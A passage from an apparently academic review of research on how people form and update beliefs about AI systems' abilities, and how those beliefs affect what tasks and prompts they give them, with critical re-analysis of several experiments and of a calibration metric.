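Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that seeing more answers need not correct these beliefs, because the answers people see depend on what they delegate, and people interpret those answers using the same theory.

They consider someone who can give easy tasks, hard tasks, both or neither to an AI, with people doing the rest. She knows how well people do and learns about the AI only from the tasks she gives it. Her choice is stable if it is the best one given her belief about the AI's ability, and if that belief fits the results she sees better than any other belief her theory allows. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If she projects fully (λ = 1), three results follow:

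- Giving the AI nothing is always stable, because she never sees anything that could change a low opinion of it.
- Giving it only the easy tasks or only the hard ones is never stable.
- Giving it everything is stable if its success rates on the two kinds of task are high enough in combination, even if it is worse than people at one of them.

Suppose people solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, and the AI solves 66% of both. It is best to give the AI only the hard problems. With 100 of each kind, this gives 144 right answers, compared with 132 if the AI does everything and 101 if people do.

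If the owner tries the best arrangement, she sees the AI solve 66% of the problems that most people fail to solve. She concludes that it is more able than people and must also be better at easy problems, so she gives it those too. It solves 66% of them, when people would have solved 78%. This should make her reconsider, but under her theory no solver can be equally good at easy and hard problems. In the logistic version of the theory, which is standard in educational testing, a solver with the ability that best fits 132 successes in 200 would solve about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

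In this logistic version, giving the AI every task is stable whenever its two success rates add up to more than people's two success rates. Dreyfuss and Raux also consider an AI that improves over time. Someone who projects adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

Real people are less stubborn than this. Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with these same success rates. Participants made 60 practice decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. One group worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with a "black box" that had no human features, which should make people less inclined to project.

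In the group with Morgan, 34% (20 people) gave the AI everything, compared with 15% (9 people) in the black-box group. Fifty-five percent made the best choice with Morgan, compared with 73% with the black box. So even with Morgan, most people settled on a choice that the theory of full projection rules out.

These percentages come from a second, smaller run. In an earlier run with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but didn't make the best choice more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment. So the evidence that a plainer presentation improves decisions, and doesn't just reduce use of the AI, comes from about 120 people.

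The black box also lowered people's initial estimate of the AI's success rate on easy problems, from 89% to 75%. Adjusting for initial opinions hardly changed the difference in full adoption, but participants' final beliefs suggest another reason for that difference. After 60 problems, the group with Morgan estimated the AI's success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, so on average they had learned that difficulty didn't affect its performance. They also estimated people's success rate on easy problems at 72%, which made the AI and people seem about equally good choices there. Some of those who gave Morgan every problem may simply have misjudged the two success rates by a few points.

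### Mistakes a person would not make

Many requests, unlike maths problems, have no clear order of difficulty. For these, people may judge a mistake by whether a sensible person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a prepared list and shows the answer to that question, which people have checked in advance. When it fails, the user gets a good answer to a question they didn't ask.

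For example, two users asked which car seat was best. Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and the other how to choose a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might have misheard the question the first way and would hardly have misheard it the second way. Dreyfuss and Raux found five such pairs among real conversations. In each pair, the users had asked for the same thing, and parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other.

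They then showed 905 people, nearly all of them parents or trying to become parents, three good answers followed by two failures. Half saw reasonable failures and half saw unreasonable ones. Unreasonable failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in link choices.

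Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the gap between their estimates cannot reflect a difference in its accuracy. Taking a strange mistake as a bad sign could still be reasonable, because chatbots that answer questions about car seats with advice on baby food may well be worse than those that don't. An experiment with one chatbot cannot test that. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection an error. A typical user knows very little about how a system works, so starting from what a person would do may be sensible. Learning about each kind of task separately would avoid some false conclusions but take longer.

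### Expecting one general ability

The owner also has to generalize between subjects, such as judging from a model's knowledge of art whether it will know about cities. Kelly and colleagues used their trivia experiment to compare how people do this for an AI and for another person. Participants estimated scores on 16 sets of questions, four from each of four topics, and two thirds of the participants saw the true score after each set. The researchers gave the AI and human counterparts similar accuracy on each topic, so an unbiased observer would have ended up with similar beliefs about both.

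Participants expected much more of the AI than of another person. Those who never saw the true scores thought the AI got 3.0 more questions right out of 12 than they did, and that another person got only 0.8 more. Seeing the scores reduced this gap, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues fitted two versions of their item response model to find out whether people thought of a counterpart as having one ability or several. One version had a single perceived ability, and the other had a separate perceived ability for each topic. The version with separate abilities predicted later estimates better for both the AI and people, which showed that participants had noticed their counterparts were better at some topics than others.

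Participants expected ability in one topic to predict ability in others much more strongly for an AI than for a person, even after feedback showed otherwise. When the AI was weak, they lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although their estimates for maths and video games had already been too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It leads people to underrate an AI at what it does best and overrate it at what it does worst.

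The study's design may make this look more like a bias than it is. Kelly and colleagues chose a language model separately for each topic to match people's accuracy on that topic, so the "AI system" that participants judged was a composite with a human-like pattern of strengths. A single real model's abilities might be more strongly correlated across topics, which would make participants' expectations more accurate.

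When participants in the study judged another person, the best-fitting model had them start from their own results and adjust for a difference in ability. When they judged an AI, a model that treated the two judgements as unrelated fitted slightly better. This suggests a limit to human projection, since people seem to rely less on their own experience of a question when they think about an AI. The shallower slope that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT agrees with this.

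### Carrying beliefs between tasks

The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found between tasks is a similar generalization. It was 3 to 4 points for every 10, depending on the statistical method. Their assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

Experience on one task affected people's expectations for the next. The order of the tasks was random, and the assistant's accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting belief on the next one even when the analysis left out the beliefs they had reported earlier. Part of the apparent carry-over could still come from people who give high numbers whatever they see.

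Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. Their benchmark is a full reset, in which a person's belief about the assistant at the end of one task doesn't affect their belief at the start of the next. That would be right for someone who knew that the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But participants knew only that they were using the same assistant, and an assistant that is good at one task is often good at another.

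How much they should carry over depends on how AI systems vary. Let V be the variance in average accuracy between systems, and W the variance in accuracy between tasks within a system. If a system turns out to be 10 points better than expected on one task, the best estimate for another task rises by 10 points times

V / (V + W)

If systems typically differ from one another by 10 points and a system's accuracy typically differs by 15 points from task to task, this is 100/(100 + 225), or 31%, so carrying over 3 points in 10 would be about right. If systems hardly differed in average accuracy, people should carry over almost nothing, and if each system were equally good at every task, they should carry over everything. Someone who knew that the assistant would be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on three tasks, in an unknown order, should even have lowered their expectations for the remaining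 tasks after seeing it do well on one. Dreyfuss and Raux note that it is still largely unknown whether AI systems rank consistently across tasks, so nobody can yet say whether people carry over too much.

A wrong belief carried over to a new task does more harm when people correct it slowly, and these participants corrected theirs at only about half the Bayesian rate. Suppose someone starts a new task expecting 75% accuracy, with as much confidence as nine earlier observations would justify, and the assistant then gets 3 of 10 answers right. By Bayes' rule their estimate should fall to 51%, but at half the rate it falls only to 63%. If they delegate whenever they expect accuracy above 60%, they will keep delegating even though the assistant got most of the answers wrong.

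The carry-over probably had a modest effect on delegation in most cases. The link between belief and delegation was strongest in the grammar task. If that link is causal, the estimates imply that ending one task with a belief 10 points higher raises the chance of delegating at the start of the next from 50% to about 51%. A 60-point difference, such as between beliefs of 30% and 90%, would raise it to about 59%.

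### When errors on easy tasks made no clear difference

If human projection holds, people should lower their opinion of a tool more when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected this too, but found no clear sign of it in the bids from their diagram experiment. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, either only on the simplest diagrams or only on the most complex ones.

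More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. With a reward of $0.50 for each success, those bids imply that risk-neutral people put the tool's chance of success at 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool's observed success rate fell by 40 points, but the implied beliefs fell by only 12. The type of diagram the tool had failed on made little difference. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

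This doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the maths experiment, where failing an easy problem instead of a hard one lowered beliefs by about 5 points, which would be worth 2.5 cents here. Given sampling error, the data are compatible with anything from a 1-cent difference in the unexpected direction to a 3-cent difference in the expected one. Anthis and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

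The effect may also be smaller in this design because everyone saw ten answers, whereas each person in the maths experiment saw one. The people who watched the tool fail on simple diagrams also watched it succeed on complex ones. According to the ability model, the failures are especially bad news and the successes are especially good news, so they can offset each other. In the arithmetic example, the model has a 44% chance of being strong if it fails an easy problem and solves a hard one, and the same chance if it solves the easy problem and fails the hard one. This holds generally in the simplest logistic version of the theory, where only the number of successes matters and not which tasks they were. A person who projected fully could therefore have bid the same in both conditions.

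"Easy" also meant something different in the two experiments. In the maths experiment, over 90% of adults could solve a typical easy problem and fewer than a quarter could solve a typical hard one. In the diagram experiment, most people could draw any of the diagrams, but the complex ones would take longer. People may therefore have judged a failure on a simple diagram less harshly than a failure at primary-school arithmetic.

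Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation that separates two properties of a tool's errors. Alignment is how well the pattern of errors matches what a user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. People rely on a pocket calculator without hesitation, even though its abilities are nothing like a person's, because they know exactly what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the attempts ran from simple to complex or the reverse, with all the errors at one end. Failing on simple diagrams went against expectations but was just as easy to notice as failing on complex ones. If people pay for clarity, the bids should have been similar in both cases.

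This explanation could also account for the earlier results. Someone who has seen a single maths answer, or two bizarre replies from a parenting chatbot, has no clear pattern to generalize from and must rely on what they would expect of a person. But Anthis and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing their results, and their experiment didn't vary how clear the pattern was. They suggest varying this by making errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by making them occur at random. Another group could be told the pattern outright.

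Some of Anthis and colleagues' other results do suggest projection. People's general expectations of AI fell more after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones. Also, among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but Dreyfuss and Raux's formula for λ would predict it, since people who know less about AI should rely more on what they know about people.

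The average bids also don't show how bids varied with difficulty, which matters most for the mix of inputs. Participants bid on two easy diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams could have bid less for those and more for the hard ones without changing their average. Two groups with the same average bid could therefore give the tool quite different mixes of diagrams.

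## Do beliefs change what people send to a model?

People change their beliefs about a model when they see its answers, and those who believe more strongly in its accuracy delegate more to it. This correlation doesn't prove that beliefs change the inputs, because people who trust a model more may also have different work or less time. To prove it, an experimenter has to give people the same model, randomly vary only what they believe about it, and compare what they send. Experiments like this have found that people word their messages differently depending on what they believe, though the best-controlled ones used simple scripted programs rather than language models. There is much less evidence about whether beliefs change which tasks people hand over. A large experiment in Denmark changed workers' beliefs about ChatGPT and found no effect on whether they used it.

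### What an experiment has to hold fixed

People who use the same language model can get different answers because they write different requests. Suppose a business owner has heard that a model is weak, so she writes a long, careful first request. A colleague who has heard that it is excellent writes one line. They get different answers, and their second requests depend on those answers as well as on what they had heard, so only their first requests show the effect of prior belief alone.

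Psychologists solved this problem by scripting the replies. The review *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to do this. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person follows a script and makes some participants believe they are writing to a computer. In the reverse version, a program follows the script and some participants believe it is a person. Either way, every participant gets the same behaviour, so any systematic difference in what the groups write must come from their beliefs.

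### Word choice with a scripted partner

In several of these experiments, participants played a picture game by typing to an unseen partner. The two took turns naming a picture and picking out the one the other had named. Some pictures had one common name and one that was unusual but acceptable, such as "bench" and "seat". The experiments tested whether participants would adopt the unusual name if their partner used it.

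In one version, participants first named the object twice with a common word, such as "bench," and saw each time that their partner had picked the right picture. The partner then used the unusual word. Participants who thought they were playing with a computer switched to that word 67% of the time, compared with 15% for those who thought they were playing with a person. The computer group usually switched even though the common word had already worked twice. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people adapt their words mainly to make sure a partner of limited ability understands them.

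People may treat computers and people differently for reasons unrelated to ability, such as politeness. Pearson, Hu and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive language behavior in HCI*, avoided this problem by telling all 20 participants that their partner was a computer. While the program appeared to start up, some participants saw a screen labelled "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and a magazine review praising its low price. Others saw "Advanced version: Professional edition", with a current date and a review praising its sophisticated technology. The program then behaved identically for everyone. Participants who had seen the basic screen adopted its words more often, and those who had seen the advanced screen rated the program as more competent, even after using it.

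Later experiments support this result, which came from only twenty people. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments, some typed and some spoken, in which people again matched their words more closely to a computer when experimenters presented it as less capable. *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction* extends the finding to unnecessary detail, such as saying "the red apple" when there is only one apple. How much speakers copied this habit depended partly on how competent their partner seemed.

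Beliefs did not affect every feature of language. In another experiment that Branigan and colleagues review, the partner described events with one of two sentence structures, such as "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" or "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer". Participants tended to copy the structure. They copied a partner they believed was a computer more than one they believed was a person, but only when they used the same verb as the partner, which may have made the choice between structures easier to notice. Beliefs may therefore matter mostly when people are aware of having a choice.

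The effect can also fade. In Brennan's 1991 Wizard of Oz study, people who thought they were typing questions to a person began with longer messages than people who thought they were typing to a computer. By the second half of the conversation, this difference had disappeared, and the length of people's questions depended only on the length of the replies.

All these results concern the third decision, how to word a request, because the game fixed the task and participants had to use the partner. Whether the choice of word affects performance depends on the system. A program with a small vocabulary might understand only one of the two words, while a current language model would understand both.

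### Writing to a chatbot or to a person

Language models are far more fluent than the programs in those experiments, so people may no longer feel a need to simplify for them. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, tested this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For any type of word, Blevins measured how much likelier a message is to contain it when the message before it did:

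P(reply contains it, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains it)

If people use words like "not" in 40% of their replies overall, but in 48% of their replies to messages that contain such words, the score is 0.08. A score of zero means people don't adapt to their partner.

Blevins concludes that people adapt their language to a language model no differently than to another person, and suggests that this happens once a system is fluent enough. Averaged over common grammatical words, such as pronouns and prepositions, people's adaptation score was 0.035 with ChatGPT in English. In two collections of conversations between people, it was 0.036 for everyday talk and about 0.02 for technical support. For nouns, the score was 0.14 with ChatGPT, 0.13 in everyday talk and 0.10 in technical support. ChatGPT adapted to its users much more than they adapted to it, scoring 0.068 for grammatical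 words and 0.44 for nouns.

This result differs from the 67% and 15% in the picture game, but the two are compatible. People use grammatical words largely without thinking, so by Branigan and colleagues' account, beliefs should affect these words least. Blevins also compared conversations on different subjects between different people, who were not randomly assigned to a partner. A null result for people versus machines also doesn't show whether users would write differently to a chatbot they thought was strong than to one they thought was weak.

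Other features of people's messages do seem to differ. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to a chatbot based on a language model. Another language model scored each message from 1 to 5. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

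Zhang and Yu suggest that customers think a chatbot is less sensitive to manners or less able to pick up nuance. Their data can't confirm this, because customers who reach a chatbot may have different problems from those who reach a person. An earlier study they cite comes closer to a proper test. In it, a chat service run jointly by people and software either disclosed or concealed that people were involved. Users who knew about the people wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. This effect depends on who users believe is reading, and not necessarily on how likely they think the answer is to be right.

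To see whether style affects performance, Zhang and Yu trained a model to identify what customers wanted, using 13,000 messages sent to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages sent to chatbots. Adding both blunter and more polished versions of the training messages raised its accuracy by 2.9%. Training it on the blunter versions alone lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they were meant to resemble the test messages. Rewriting the test messages to resemble those sent to human agents also lowered accuracy, by 1.9%. Variety in the training data evidently helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much the customers' blunter style had reduced accuracy.

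### Overselling and underselling a language model

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues comes closest to the required test with real language models. They used a weak, a middling and a strong model from both OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Before starting, each of the 162 participants read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of the company's other two models. The page described either the model they would use or one of the other two from the same company. Nine people took part for each pairing of a real and a described model, so 54 read about a stronger model than the one they used, 54 read about a weaker one, and 54 read an accurate description.

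Everyone then did the same three tasks in the same order: reproducing a picture, applying for a sales job and making up funny phrases from initials. For the letters CRTW, one high-scoring entry was "Cats Request Tuna Weekends". They were told to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry in each won $10.

On the phrase task, the oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, and shorter ones. Morabito and colleagues had a language model label each message as directive, such as "Try again", or collaborative, such as a request to keep the animal theme but make it funnier. Undersold participants sent markedly more collaborative messages. They also relied less on the model's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the similarity between participants' final phrases and the closest message from the model averaged 0.32 for the oversold group, 0.17 for the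 undersold group and 0.15 for people given an accurate description. Only overselling seemed to make a difference on this measure.

On the other two tasks, the share of collaborative messages hardly varied with the description. In the job application task, all three groups submitted texts very close to the model's draft, which already met most of the requirements. In the picture task, the same image generator drew every picture, and the language model only refined the request.

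Morabito and colleagues suggest that oversold participants kept asking again because the model failed to deliver what they expected. There is a simpler explanation that their published comparisons of messages do not exclude, because the three groups used different models:

| Number of participants using | A weak model | A middling model | A strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 | 18 | 0 |
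| Accurate description | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Undersold | 0 | 18 | 36 |

The strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so two thirds of the oversold group had a weak model and two thirds of the undersold group had a strong one. Anyone might send a string of short demands to a model that keeps producing unfunny phrases, whatever they had read about it. Only the participants with a middling model allow a comparison of all three groups at the same model strength, and there were just 18 in each group.

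Morabito and colleagues' design allows a better comparison, because they paired every description equally often with every model from the same company. The 54 people who read about a strong model therefore used the same mix of models as the 54 who read about a weak one, so any difference between the two groups' messages would come from the description. The length of the first message would be even more informative, because no answer could have influenced it. The researchers recorded that length, but they report differences only for whole conversations.

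Chance could also explain some of the differences. The researchers tracked 17 measures of behaviour on each of three tasks and did not correct their p-values for multiple comparisons. Even if the descriptions had no effect, about two or three of the 51 comparisons would fall below the usual 5% threshold. The difference in similarity to the model's wording is less likely to be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.001. The effect was largest on the phrase task, which may be because that task was open-ended, or because it always came last, after people had been disappointed or pleasantly surprised during the first two tasks.

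Moving up one level of real capability raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving up one level of description, for example from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance. Based on the reported p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.4. The experiment did not detect an effect of description, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large one. The grading was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed with human raters' scores only about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.3.

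Like the picture game, this experiment gives evidence about how people word their requests and how long they persist. Because the researchers chose the tasks, it can't show whether someone who had read a glowing description would have brought the model harder tasks.

People may also form beliefs about a system's motives, as well as its abilities. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had participants talk to the same conversational AI after reading that its motives were caring, that they were manipulative, or that it had none. They report that participants who perceived a caring motive also found the AI more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. These are opinions about the AI, not inputs to it, but they make an effect on inputs plausible, since someone who finds a chatbot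 caring may confide in it more. The comparison is also based on the motives participants perceived rather than the ones they read about, and someone who was inclined to like the AI might have perceived a caring motive whatever they had read.

### Adapting to a model they were not told about

People also change their inputs when nobody tells them anything about the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. Each person wrote at least ten prompts, and the top fifth earned an extra $8. The researchers randomly gave some people DALL-E 2 and others its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which.

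People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened from one attempt to the next. They were also more likely to reuse and refine their previous prompt. The extra words added content, since nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the text in both groups.

The two groups had no reason to hold different beliefs at the start, so any systematic difference between them must have come from the pictures they saw. The difference is therefore adaptation to outputs, not an effect of prior belief. Beliefs may still have played a part if people concluded from the first few pictures that the generator could follow detailed instructions. But people could also have kept whatever worked without forming any opinion of the generator. In either case, people changed their inputs in response to what the model did, so performative prediction can represent the change.

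Jahani and colleagues then ran both groups' prompts through both generators. The table shows the gain in similarity to the target picture, compared with running DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The total gain of 0.0164 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of it to the better generator and the rest to the better prompts, because running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084.

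As in the calculus example, the split depends on which change comes first. Changing the prompts first, while still using DALL-E 2, adds only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing the generator then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. The detailed prompts helped only with a generator that could follow them, so most of their benefit depends on making both changes.

A third group used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in a hidden step before the generator received it. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because the rewriting added details that weren't in the target picture or changed what the person had meant. In such a system, the image generator's input depends on the rewriting model as well as on the user.

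Better performance was associated with longer prompts here, while in Morabito and colleagues' phrase task, the people who expected the most wrote the shortest messages. These results are compatible, because a user might give a capable model a long briefing, expecting it to use the detail, or a single line, expecting it to fill in the rest.

Jahani and colleagues' own theory allows for both. A user with skill s puts effort x into prompting a model of capacity θ, and each unit of effort costs k. She gets a result worth 1 − e^(−θsx), so her best effort is

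x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Jahani and colleagues state that the best effort rises with the model's capacity, θ, but under the formula this holds only while θs/k is below about 2.7. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the best effort from 3.5 to 3.7, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the best effort from 3.2 to 2.3. The user has to choose her effort based on the capacity she believes the model has until she sees some answers. A more favourable description of the model could therefore lengthen or shorten her first prompt.

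### Which tasks people hand over

Experiments with assigned tasks can't show whether beliefs change what people choose to delegate. The release of a new model can change expectations suddenly, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the model and often the price change at the same time. The study of Cursor users has this problem, since it covered a period with two major releases. A better test would be news that changed a model's reputation but not the model, such as a correction to a published test score.

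An experiment on programmers' productivity accidentally produced some evidence about task choice. METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Comparing the completion times should show how much AI speeds up the work. In the first version of the study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second version, which began in August 2025, gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers.

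By then, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. Some also said they had begun to attempt different kinds of tasks with AI agents, choosing work that suited the agents' strengths.

Withholding tasks like this can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. The average saving is 30%, but if she withholds the tasks where AI would save 50%, the estimate will be 10%. METR's new estimates were savings of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, neither clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

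METR attributes the withholding mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, which suggests that beliefs affected which tasks they were willing to risk doing by hand. This resembles the second decision, which tasks to give a model, but here the developers were choosing tasks for an experiment. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made tedious work less attractive. AI tools had improved since the first study too, so beliefs and tools changed together. High expectations also don't prove that AI would have saved much time on the missing tasks. METR notes that its earlier study found developers' estimates of their own speedup unreliable.

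### Whether people use a model at all

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, directly tested whether beliefs change use. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. They told a randomly selected group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on tasks in the workers' jobs. Two weeks later, they asked the workers what they had done since.

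The information changed workers' beliefs, and the change was still there after two weeks. But the information had little effect on whether they intended to use ChatGPT and no effect on whether they did. These results mainly concern the first decision, whether to use a model at all, though workers also stated their intentions task by task.

The survey suggests why the beliefs made so little difference. Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Some teachers and journalists said it would make their work less enjoyable. Among people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task, 36% of those who had used it before planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks, compared with 3% of those who had never used it.

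A change in belief can change the inputs only if the person is free to act on it and it moves them across their threshold. A bank employee who isn't allowed to use ChatGPT will send it nothing at work, however useful she thinks it is. In the parenting chatbot experiment, by contrast, acting on a belief took one click, and people who had seen only reasonable mistakes were more likely to choose the chatbot. The Danish experiment also changed beliefs about saving time, which are related to b(x|f) but not the same. Two weeks may also be too short for people to change their habits.

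A later Danish survey fits the idea that employers matter. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages*, 64% of workers had used AI chatbots at work, compared with 83% in companies that actively supported their use. With that support, the gap between men and women was 5 percentage points instead of 12. Companies that encourage chatbots may have more work that suits them, so this doesn't prove that encouragement caused the differences. If it did, an employer's permission and training would affect who sends anything to a model far more than the experts' estimates did.

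## How closely do models perform as people expect?

When people are free to act on their beliefs about a model, the results depend on how well those beliefs match what it can do. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues scored that match for eight language models. GPT-4 ranked first when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a lot. This would suggest that the most capable model was the riskiest to rely on, but the evidence is weak because the scoring method can produce the same reversal even if GPT-4's errors are no harder to anticipate than a weaker model's. Newer studies, however, show current models failing at things people find easy. Several methods could bring beliefs and performance closer together, but researchers have tested few of them on users.

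### Weighted generalized accuracy

The score is called weighted generalized accuracy. For a single question, it is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is a person's posterior belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on failures. The score is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong. The same α determines the deployment threshold, α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

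Suppose the business owner has seen a model write some good summaries and gives it an 80% chance of writing each of ten emails well. The model writes seven good emails and three bad ones. With α = 1, each good email adds 0.8 and each bad one adds 0.2, for a total of 6.2. Vafa and colleagues divide this by the highest possible total, 10, to get a score of 0.62.

With α = 99, each bad email adds 99 × 0.2 = 19.8. The total is 5.6 + 59.4 = 65 out of a possible 7 + 297 = 304, so the score falls to 0.21. The seven good emails now hardly count, so the score is close to 0.2, the owner's average disbelief in the three bad ones.

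The formula does not always reward accurate beliefs. When α = 1, it is the same payment scheme that gave the owner an incentive to claim certainty when she was only 80% sure.

### The ranking of eight models

Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs with BERT, the small model they had trained on their survey. They asked each of the eight models 500 random pairs of questions and compared the model's result on one question in each pair with the belief people would hold after seeing the model's answer to the other.

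| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

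GPT-4 scored best at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 99% it scored worst, and Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models can't answer.

### Why the reversal is weak evidence

The estimated beliefs depend on the model only through whether it answered the first question of the pair correctly. A more accurate model gets more of these first questions right, so it tends to raise beliefs about all questions, including those it later gets wrong. At a 99% threshold, almost nothing else affects the score.

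Suppose people who have seen a model answer one question correctly think it has a 64% chance of answering any other question correctly, and people who have seen it answer wrongly think the chance is 58%, whatever the questions are about. Their average belief is then 62.8% for a strong model that is right 80% of the time and 60.4% for a weak model that is right 40% of the time. The strong model scores higher at a 50% threshold (0.577 versus 0.479), but the weak model scores higher at a 99% threshold (0.397 versus 0.382).

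These four numbers are close to the published ones for GPT-4 and Alpaca, and they show the same reversal. But in this example, the two models' errors are equally hard to anticipate, and people underestimate the strong model by 17 points and overestimate the weak one by 20.

Dividing by the highest possible total also hides how often each model fails. If people in the example handed over each question with a probability equal to their belief, the strong model would give them about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the weak one about 36. If they really had a threshold of 99%, they wouldn't hand over any questions to either model, because no belief in the example is above 64%.

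The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is also only 0.013, and the table gives no standard errors. If GPT-4 missed 125 of the 500 questions, and beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of GPT-4's average would also be about 0.013.

The published columns don't quite fit the formula, either. If they all came from the same pairs, a model's fall in score between the 50% and 99% thresholds could be at most 9.8 times its fall between 90% and 99%. Alpaca's falls are 0.074 and 0.005, a ratio of about 15. The columns may come from different samples or a slightly different calculation. Either way, the third decimal place is not very reliable. Vafa and colleagues found a similar reversal with a second measure, cross-entropy, but at a 99% threshold that measure also depends almost entirely on failures.

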